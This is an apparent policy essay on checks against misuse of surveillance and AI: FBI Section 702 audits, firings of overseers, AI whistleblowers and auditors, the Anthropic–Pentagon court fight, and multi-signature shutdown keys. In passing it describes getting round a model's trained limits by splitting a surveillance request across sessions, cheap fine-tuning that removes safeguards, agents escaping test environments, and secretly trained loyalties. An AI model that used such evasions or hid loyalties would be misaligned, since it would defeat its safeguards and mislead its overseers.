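Courts and legislatures can stop only the misuse they hear about, usually from an auditor, an inspector or an employee willing to talk. After the protests of June 2020, the FBI searched a database of intercepted messages for the names of 133 people whom police had arrested. None of them could have challenged the search in court, because they had no way of knowing about it. Justice Department auditors found it, and a judge described it in an opinion that the public first saw in May 2023.

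### How auditors caught the FBI

The messages came from Section 702 surveillance, which targets foreigners abroad but also collects their communications with Americans. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a search must be intended to find foreign intelligence, be reasonably tailored to that purpose, and rest on specific facts suggesting that it will succeed.

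Many searches had far too little evidence to justify them. NTD, an American news outlet that quoted the opinion, reports that an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but the auditors found enough evidence to justify searching for only eight of the donors. FBI staff also searched for people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

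Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* reports that the court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in all. That total is higher than the number of times somebody decided to break the rules, because FBI software let staff submit a long list of names as one "batch job", and every name counted as a search. The donor list alone would make up about 7 per cent of a total that size.

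The searches were improper, but there is no proof that they were meant to hurt political opponents. The inspector general reports that the auditors blamed many of them on "fundamental misunderstandings" of the rules, and the FBI searched for information about both protesters on the left and rioters on the right. Still, an analyst who wanted to investigate a candidate's donors for political reasons could have given the same explanation about foreign influence.

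The auditors worked for the Justice Department, which also runs the FBI, so they weren't independent. They were effective partly because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has to approve the programme every year and expects a report on violations. In 2018 it ruled that the FBI's repeated improper searches broke both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In April 2022 it warned that it might substantially limit how many FBI staff could see the data.

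The FBI changed its rules several times in response:

- from 2019, staff had to write down why they were searching for an American;
- in 2021 and 2022, it required advance approval for sensitive searches and changed its software to prevent accidental ones;
- in 2023, it introduced escalating penalties for staff who repeatedly broke the rules through negligence;
- in April 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every search for an American, barred political appointees from approving sensitive ones, and told the Justice Department to audit every one within 180 days.

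HSToday reported that an FBI audit after the early reforms found 96 per cent of searches compliant, a 14 per cent improvement on the previous audit. The inspector general put compliance at 98.6 per cent for the year to April 2025. Searches for Americans fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, according to AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025). They then rose by about a third in 2025.

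Most of the improvement came from searching less. If 96 per cent of the 119,383 searches in 2022 were compliant, about 4,800 broke the rules. At 98.6 per cent, the 7,413 searches of 2025 would include about 100 violations, but even at the 2022 rate they would have included fewer than 300. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that the drop in searches worried them, because agents afraid of making a mistake may miss a real threat.

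### Searches that nobody counted

These rates cover only the searches the FBI recorded. Its software also let agents filter the results of one search for particular people, including Americans. The FBI didn't treat filtering as a new search, so agents could read an American's messages without the required approval. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an article by critics of the programme, points out that the audits and the annual count both missed these searches.

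Gaps in the records can make a compliance rate misleading. Suppose the FBI logs 10,000 searches and 98.6 per cent of them are compliant, but agents run another 3,000 through the filter without approval. The true rate is then 9,860 out of 13,000, or about 76 per cent. Nobody outside the government knows the real number of filter searches.

The Justice Department told the court about the problem in February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off in March and later restored a modified version, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026). The filter was therefore running for most of the year the inspector general examined. On 17 March 2026 the court ruled on search filters again and reportedly ordered the government to rebuild them.

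The law gave the government 180 days to publish that ruling or a summary of it, but apparently set no penalty for missing the deadline. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that publication was 44 days late by 27 October. Eight days after the ruling, during the campaign to renew Section 702, the government had issued a fact sheet that credited the FBI with 98.9 per cent compliance but didn't mention the court's findings. Members of Congress couldn't read in public the ruling that cast doubt on that figure.

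Supporters of the programme have a reasonable reply. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), written by one of them, notes that the FBI now records filter searches and restricts them like any other search. The Justice Department also reported the problem itself, but it did so years into a scandal over this kind of search, and to a court that could shut the programme down.

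### How a president disables an overseer

While the FBI was reporting better numbers, the people who checked them were losing their jobs or independence. The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, set up in 2020 to check the bureau's searches, always had more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 its staff learned that the office would become part of another division and lose its director's post. The director resigned the next month.

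On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate waste and abuse inside federal departments. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that he had broken the law. But she declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

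The same week in January, the White House told the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board to leave. Congress created this five-member board to check that counterterrorism programmes, including Section 702, respect people's rights. Their removal left one Republican, two members short of a quorum. Two of the Democrats sued. A district judge found the removals unlawful and ordered the government to reinstate the two, according to Midpage's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The government appealed, and the appeals court paused the case until the Supreme Court decided a similar one about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported.

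Since 1935, the Supreme Court had let Congress protect the FTC's members from dismissal without good cause. It reversed that position by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, and that "subordinates who exercise the President's power are subject to removal by him". His main argument is that voters can hold a president accountable for what the FTC does, but cannot punish a commissioner whom nobody can dismiss.

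That argument is weaker for an official whose job is to tell voters what the president is doing, and the ruling may allow such an official to be protected from dismissal. The Court said that a body which "exercises no part of the executive power" might still have protection. The privacy board has a better claim to this exception than the FTC, because it gives advice and writes reports, while the FTC writes rules and sues companies. But the board's statute doesn't mention dismissal, so its former members must persuade judges both that Congress meant to protect them and that the Constitution allows it. On the first point, they argue that Congress showed its intent when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a clause that had let the president dismiss members at will (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

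| Overseer | What happened | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Trump dismissed two Democrats in March 2025 | The president may dismiss any commissioner |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Trump removed three Democrats in January 2025 | An appeals court heard two members' case by November 2026; the staff still publish reports |
| Inspectors general | Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 | A judge found the dismissals unlawful but reinstated nobody |
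| Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' complaints of retaliation | Trump dismissed a Democratic member in February 2025 | The Supreme Court declined to hear her case |
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | It lost its director and its separate status in 2025 | In October 2025 the reorganisation awaited final approval |

On the day of the FTC ruling, the Supreme Court also let Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook stay in her post while she fights her dismissal, according to Ballotpedia. For now, a Fed governor has more protection from dismissal than the people who oversee the government's use of surveillance powers.

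An oversight body can keep working after losing its leaders. The privacy board's staff published a long report on Section 702 in 2026, and the Justice Department's inspector general criticised the FBI for neglecting its audit office. But the people who replace those leaders know what happened to their colleagues, and an inspector who fears for her job may hold back even without an explicit warning.

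### Overseers that are harder to remove

South Africa's constitution gives its Public Protector, who investigates misconduct by officials, more security than any of the American bodies in the table. The National Assembly chooses her by a 60 per cent vote, and the president appoints her for a single term of seven years. Removing her requires a finding of misconduct, incapacity or incompetence and a two-thirds vote of the Assembly. She must publish her reports unless circumstances are exceptional.

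These thresholds mattered when Thuli Madonsela investigated President Jacob Zuma. His party held 264 of the 400 seats when she took office in 2009, enough to appoint her but three too few to remove her. In 2014 she reported that Zuma had improperly benefited from public spending on his private home. The Constitutional Court ruled two years later that he could not ignore her findings, and he repaid part of the money. Her last report, on a wealthy family's influence over his government, led to a judicial inquiry.

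This protection had a drawback under her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane. Judges repeatedly overturned her reports, and the Constitutional Court found that she had not been honest in one case, but the Assembly did not remove her until September 2023, near the end of her term. A high threshold for dismissal protects bad overseers as well as good ones, so it makes sense to set a high threshold for appointment too.

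Underfunding is another way to weaken an overseer, and Madonsela often complained that her office had too little money. In October 2025 the White House budget office withheld funds from the council that supports the American inspectors general, and several of their websites went offline. The budget office later released some of the money. Fixing an overseer's budget several years ahead would make it harder to weaken the overseer this way.

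After *Slaughter*, Congress may find it easiest to protect an overseer that belongs to Congress. One example is the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency, whose head serves a single 15-year term. The president picks the head, usually from a list that congressional leaders recommend, and the Senate confirms the choice, but the president cannot unilaterally dismiss the head. In May 2025, the office refused a request from Elon Musk's government-efficiency team to send staff there, saying that it belongs to the legislature.

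An office that answers to Congress, such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), can't give orders. The Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The GAO could inspect every AI shutdown order and publish what it found, but a judge would have to cancel the order. The GAO can also go years without a permanent head. When Gene Dodaro's term ended in December 2025, his deputy became acting head until a president and the Senate could agree on a successor.

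### What Snowden changed

When official overseers know about an abuse but can't or won't reveal it, the public may be able to learn of it only from an employee. Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 ended the government's secret reading of "relevant" in the Patriot Act. They also made it easier to challenge surveillance in court. About three months before the first article appeared, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that their messages had been intercepted. An order Snowden leaked named a telephone company, and the American Civil Liberties Union, one of its customers, sued within a week.

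Congress responded in 2015 by letting the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers who can argue against the government. This has had some effect. The Volokh Conspiracy complains that one of these lawyers persuaded the court to limit what the NSA reveals about Americans when it helps vet foreigners travelling to the United States.

The disclosures had much less effect on Section 702. Congress kept renewing it, and the FBI searched its data for protesters and donors years after the programme became public. A whistleblower exposes what officials are doing when he copies the files, and nobody can count on another to come forward when they adopt a new practice.

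Snowden also suffered for his disclosures. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia ever since. His critics fairly object that he took too much, including many documents about legitimate foreign operations unrelated to Americans' privacy. But it is unclear how else the public would have learned of the programme, since two senators knew about it and couldn't say so.

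Snowden had been an intelligence contractor, and in 2018 Congress gave such contractors some protection from retaliation, but only if they report to approved recipients, such as an inspector general. In 2019 an intelligence officer reported to an inspector general, Michael Atkinson, that Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson told Congress that a complaint existed, and Trump dismissed him seven months later. Protection of this kind is worth less if the president can choose who receives the complaints.

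### Whistleblowers at AI companies

If an official telephones an AI company and asks it to cut off a critic, the best witness is the employee who takes the call or closes the account. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had given such employees good reason to keep quiet. Departing staff had to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and said it would not enforce the agreements.

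California law now requires some protections that had depended on developers' goodwill. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. These developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and tell the employee every month what they have done about the report.

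The law is poorly suited to reports of political misuse. It mainly protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and their report must concern a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who reveals that her company closed an opposition party's account would be reporting neither a breach of the Act nor a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

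An older California law protects employees who report a violation of a statute or regulation to the authorities. It might protect an employee who reports that the company broke election law or hid an illegal agreement with a competitor. But a company that cuts off a critic for its own reasons usually breaks no law, so the employee would be reporting conduct that is shameful but legal. A legislature could close this gap by protecting anyone who reports that an official asked the company to suspend an account, or that the company suspended it because of the user's politics.

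A whistleblower's report also needs evidence. Snowden had copies of court orders, but a request made by telephone may leave no record. A rule requiring companies to log every government request about an account, including spoken ones, would give an employee evidence to show an investigator.

### Auditors whom the company pays

Companies can hire people to check on them. Under the White House accord of September 2026, each of the six signatories promised assessments by an external auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this arrangement with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Those auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, but 59 per cent actually did.

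For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered on its own. AI auditors may also care more about their reputations than those in Gujarat did. But a legislature could copy the whole package, since AI developers can also pay audit fees into a central fund.

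Outside evaluators have already examined AI companies' models, but on the companies' terms. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 and received unusually sensitive information about how the model reasoned. METR disclosed that, in return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see far more than one who visits before a product launch. But the pledges are not evidence that any evaluator has started work, and no report by one appears to be public yet. Amodei made the proposal as part of a plan to slow the development of dangerous AI, so the evaluators would naturally focus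 on what the models can do. Someone testing a model would never see decisions made by executives and lawyers, such as Anthropic's decision to cut off Windsurf.

State law doesn't fill the gap. California's Act requires developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and whether they use outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. The plan Newsom published in November would add independent testing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. Both laws are about safety, and neither gives anyone a clear duty to ask why a company closed an account.

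New York City's AI audit law has a poor record, which shows that such laws need thorough enforcement. Since 2023, employers who use automated hiring tools have had to publish a yearly audit for racial and gender bias. The city's enforcement agency checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17.

Auditors can have a wider role, as they do under the European Union's Digital Services Act. The Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and public debate, and to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether they have done so properly. The company still picks the auditor, but may not tie the fee to the result or keep the same firm for more than ten years in a row.

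### What an auditor of account suspensions would need

An auditor looking for political misuse would have to examine the accounts a company suspends as well as its models, and a random sample would probably miss the politically motivated suspensions. Suppose a company suspends 100,000 accounts a month, mostly for fraud and spam, and 20 of them belong to political groups that an official wanted silenced. An auditor who checks 500 suspensions at random has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the 20.

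The FBI's experience suggests a better method. Since 2024 the Justice Department has had to audit every recorded search for an American, not just a sample. An AI auditor could likewise check every suspension of a political party, candidate, news organisation or direct competitor, and compare it with how the company treated other customers who did the same thing. The auditor would also need the raw server records, because a suspension that staff labelled a technical fault might otherwise go uncounted, as the FBI's filter searches did.

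The table shows how each kind of overseer does on three questions of the survival test. They all fail the fourth, whether the overseer can undo the harm, because none can order a company to restore an account.

| Overseer | Will it learn of the breach? | Can it act without the violator's consent? | Can the violator disable it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government auditors who report to a court | Yes, if the system records it | Yes, by telling the judge | Yes, by cutting staff, though the judge may object |
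| Inspector general or privacy board | Often, if officials hand over the files | Yes, by reporting to Congress | Yes, by dismissing its leaders |
| Congress's own auditor | Often, though it may have to sue for records | Yes, by publishing | Not without Congress |
| Whistleblower | Only if somebody inside objects | Yes, at great personal risk | Only by finding or frightening the person first |
| Auditor whom the company pays | Only if the contract covers suspensions | Only if the contract allows publication | Yes, by hiring another firm |
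| Embedded evaluator | Only with access to suspension records | Unclear until the companies publish their terms | Yes, by withdrawing access, unless a contract or law prevents it |

Speed matters as much as independence in oversight. The public learned of the search for the 133 protesters almost three years after their arrests, and a campaign that loses its AI system in October has only about a month until a November election. The law could require a company to notify the overseer and the user on the day it suspends a political account, and to tell the user whether a government had asked for the suspension. A party that received this notice could go before a judge the next morning.

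## Limits built into the AI system and control shared among several parties

Auditors and inspectors usually find misuse after the harm is done, so it would be better to make misuse difficult in the first place. Developers can train an AI system to refuse certain work, or build a shutdown mechanism that nobody can operate alone. With either safeguard, less depends on whether the person who made the promise keeps it.

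### When AI replaces the people who might refuse

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. KGB special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this obstacle. Their argument rests on roughly four premises:

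- people who seize or abuse power by force have needed many helpers, and some helpers refuse or talk;
- AI systems could eventually do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts;
- those systems would obey whoever controls them, perhaps because somebody had trained them, openly or secretly, to be loyal to one leader;
- a small group could have far more capable AI than its opponents.

All four are open to doubt. Soldiers and officials have often obeyed terrible orders, as the American army did when it removed Japanese Americans from the West Coast, so the need for helpers was never a dependable check. AI can already do much of an analyst's work, but it can't yet arrest anyone. Its obedience isn't certain either. AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026 without their developers intending it, and anybody plotting a coup would have to worry about similar surprises.

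A leader's opponents would normally have good AI too, because several companies sell models of similar ability. But emergency powers over AI could let her suspend their systems and keep her own running, which would create the imbalance that the fourth premise describes.

The argument also applies to abuses much smaller than a coup. An official who wanted to pick out 10,000 critics from millions of messages once needed many analysts, any of whom might have called a journalist, but with a capable model he might need only one analyst.

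### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War concerned two uses of this kind, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company's terms for military users banned both, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

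That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

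Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential.

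Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

On 3 March Hegseth formalized the exclusion under section 3252, a statute covering the military's national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

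### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under FASCSA. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's other measures on 26 March. The administration then removed the labels and took steps to let its employees and contractors use Claude again, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026).

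The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. In a passage quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and sided with Anthropic on nearly everything. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She held that sabotage and subversion here meant covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them by email.

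Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law required. He had to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but his letters didn't discuss any. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from its under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from doing any business with the company.

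Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in his four-page memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin left the department free to choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the FASCSA exclusion. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology industry association.

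On this reading, a company manipulates a model by training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic did so with "noble intentions" but called the manipulation a "certainty", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk reports that he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". He pointed to cases in which Claude had not performed tasks that government users requested, and to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to be used in a military operation abroad.

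The majority also let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one system at a time, according to the National Law Review. The majority found no link between the exclusion and Anthropic's speech, because the department had kept working with the company through years of public advocacy and excluded it only after Anthropic refused the contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and so cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review article gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. Under the majority's reading, that company might also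 count as a supply-chain risk, because it can "deny" the government its product.

The majority's factual case is weaker than its reading of the word. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's queries, and cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim to the contrary. The majority therefore relied on what Anthropic could do in training and in later updates. One set of refusals the government cited occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

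But the department had some reason to worry about training. It tests each new Claude model before use, but no set of tests can cover every situation a soldier might face. At the hearing in May, Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Yet every supplier's model is a black box, as the government conceded in California, and the department excluded only Anthropic.

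The two courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit is probably right that the refusal started the dispute, and the department could lawfully have ended its contract over that alone. Lin better explains how far the government went. A disagreement over contract terms doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop a military caterer from buying Claude for its accounts, or why Michael's memo complained about the press. The judges also had public posts from the president and the defence secretary as evidence, and few people harmed by a misused order will have evidence like that.

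### What happened next

Lin's permanent injunction still protects Anthropic from the section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA exclusion remains in force, according to a second article in the National Law Review. The government has therefore kept Claude out of defence work under one statute despite losing in court over the other.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case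 Next?*, thinks this one will probably succeed because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

On 30 March, four days after Lin first blocked the government, California Governor Newsom ordered a state official to review federal designations independently. Mondaq notes that the order may conflict with federal law, which generally overrides state policy. Even if the order survives, it covers only what California's own agencies buy. It could reduce the harm to a blacklisted company, but it couldn't win back any defence contractors as customers.

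### Who controls the limit

Suppose Anthropic wins in the end, and the military comes to depend on a Claude model that won't carry out mass surveillance of Americans. That model would protect protesters better than another promise from the department, because it would refuse to give an analyst their home addresses however the department's lawyers defined "tracking".

It also gives Anthropic power over the state. Nobody elected Amodei, and a company that can decide what the army's software will do might decide badly, or in its own interest. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, supported the government in court. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier able to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. Ukraine's army may have experienced this during its 2022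 offensive, when Elon Musk ordered Starlink coverage cut, according to Reuters.

How much power the company gets depends on the kind of limit. If Anthropic publishes a limit, trains it into the model and lets the department test the result, the company makes one decision before delivery and has no part in later operations. If the company can grant exceptions, it has a say each time someone requests one. Michael claims that Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company whenever they needed an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is accurate, the department had good reason to reject that suggestion.

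Hidden limits would be worse. The department told Lin's court that Anthropic could "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and political judgments. Nothing in the record suggested Anthropic planned to do so. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have the same general worry about secret loyalties, which they apply to company executives as well as presidents. Independent testers should therefore look for undisclosed limits and loyalties in any model a government relies on.

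Congress could best answer both sides by setting the limits itself. A statute could forbid federal agencies to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans and require every supplier to build that ban into its models. Elected representatives would then have made the decision, and the department couldn't avoid the limit by changing suppliers, as it can now. It reached its agreement with OpenAI on the day it dropped Anthropic.

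### How strong a built-in limit is

The disputed bans were less technical than the D.C. Circuit's opinion suggests. Software around the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful use and sometimes block it. The software around the military version can't block anything and only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Lin found that the usage policy for the department was "a purely contractual limit" with no technical means of enforcement. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its terms through training. Both statements can be true if Katsas meant a future model, but it follows that the department excluded Anthropic largely over a written promise that the department itself would have had to keep.

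A developer trains a limit into a model by giving it many examples of forbidden requests and adjusting its weights until it usually refuses them. Nobody can read and check the resulting limit as they could a line of code. A patient user can often get around it by rephrasing the request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps. For example, an analyst might first ask which phones were near a courthouse and then, in a separate session, ask where the phones on a list were overnight.

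Anyone who can retrain a model can also weaken the limits built into it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. Models and safeguards have improved greatly since then, but a government with a model's weights and competent engineers could probably still do the same.

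Technical limits can also prevent a developer from shutting a model down. MLex's *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* reports that Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit it has no way to block the military's use of Claude after delivery. The military therefore doesn't need Anthropic to promise not to shut down a running model, but an opposition party that reaches Claude through Anthropic's servers doesn't have this technical protection.

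The party could get something similar by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, on its own computers. No company could then suspend the party's account, but the party might have to accept a weaker model, and the police could still seize the computers. If the model proved dangerous, nobody could switch off all the copies, which is the problem that emergency powers over AI are supposed to solve.

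### Three signatures out of five

A government that wants to keep the switch can require several people to operate it. Suppose five people each hold a digital key, and a shutdown order takes effect only if at least three of them sign it. Each would agree to misuse the power with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. There are ten ways to choose three people out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance that at least three agree is

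*10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058*

Misuse would succeed about 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if one such person held the power alone.

Sharing control need not make a real emergency more dangerous. If each keyholder is independently unreachable with probability 0.1, a single holder would miss one emergency in ten. If any three of five holders can order a shutdown, it fails only when at least three are unreachable, which happens about 0.9 per cent of the time. The table shows the failure rates for other thresholds.

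| Signatures needed | Misuse succeeds | A needed shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single holder | 20% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 67% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 41% |

Requiring three or four of five people to sign makes misuse less likely and the switch more reliable than giving one person sole control. Misuse becomes far more likely if any one of the five can use the switch alone, and the switch becomes unreliable if all five must sign.

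The number of signatures required should depend on what the order does, and so should its time limit. Four signatures would be appropriate for suspending a political party's account, and two might be enough to stop a model that is attacking hospitals.

These figures overstate the reliability of shared control in one respect, because they leave out honest mistakes by keyholders who can be reached. If each keyholder who is reached rejects a justified shutdown one time in ten, the three-signature rule fails about 5 per cent of the time.

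The assumption that keyholders decide independently matters even more. Keyholders who belong to the same party, read the same intelligence and fear the same attack will tend to agree. If the group acts like a single keyholder half the time, the chance of misuse rises from 5.8 to about 13 per cent.

If one person appoints all five keyholders, the gain can vanish. A president who chose five people certain to follow her lead would have as much power as if she held the only key. She could even be better off, because she could tell the public that an independent panel had approved the order. If her appointees were less certain to comply, and each decided separately with an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to misuse, three or more would still agree 94 per cent of the time.

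Different bodies should therefore choose the keyholders, and at least one should answer to the opposition. The Constitution makes this difficult for federal powers. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss any keyholder who exercises executive power, and under *Bowsher v. Synar*, Congress can't give such a role to someone it can remove. Judges are the obvious exception, since they already approve search warrants and the president can't dismiss them. California could divide control more easily because its voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor. The legislature could require both to sign a shutdown order.

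### What exists already

In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key among several holders. If three holders are needed to recover the key, a computer draws a curve called a parabola and hides the key at the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis. Each holder receives a different point on the curve. Any three points determine a parabola, so three holders together can find the key. Two holders learn nothing about it, because a parabola can be drawn through their two points and any possible value of the key. Newer methods let the holders sign an order jointly without ever putting the whole key in one place, where somebody could copy it.

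ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's naming system, has used shared control since 2010. At least three of seven volunteers from around the world must normally attend a ceremony before its staff can use the master key that protects the system against forgery. The volunteers couldn't travel in April 2020 because of the pandemic, so several sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. ICANN handled this openly and nothing went wrong, but the episode shows that an emergency can leave an organisation holding all the keys that are meant to limit its power.

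AI companies use a narrower form of shared control. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people must authorise access to its model weights. This makes theft by one employee harder, but both people work for Anthropic, so it would not stop a decision by management. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, discusses hardware that would carry out a risky training run only if several parties approved it. That remains a proposal. No AI developer appears to have a shutdown mechanism that needs a signature from anyone outside the company. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide alone after consulting two colleagues.

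### Once the promise is broken

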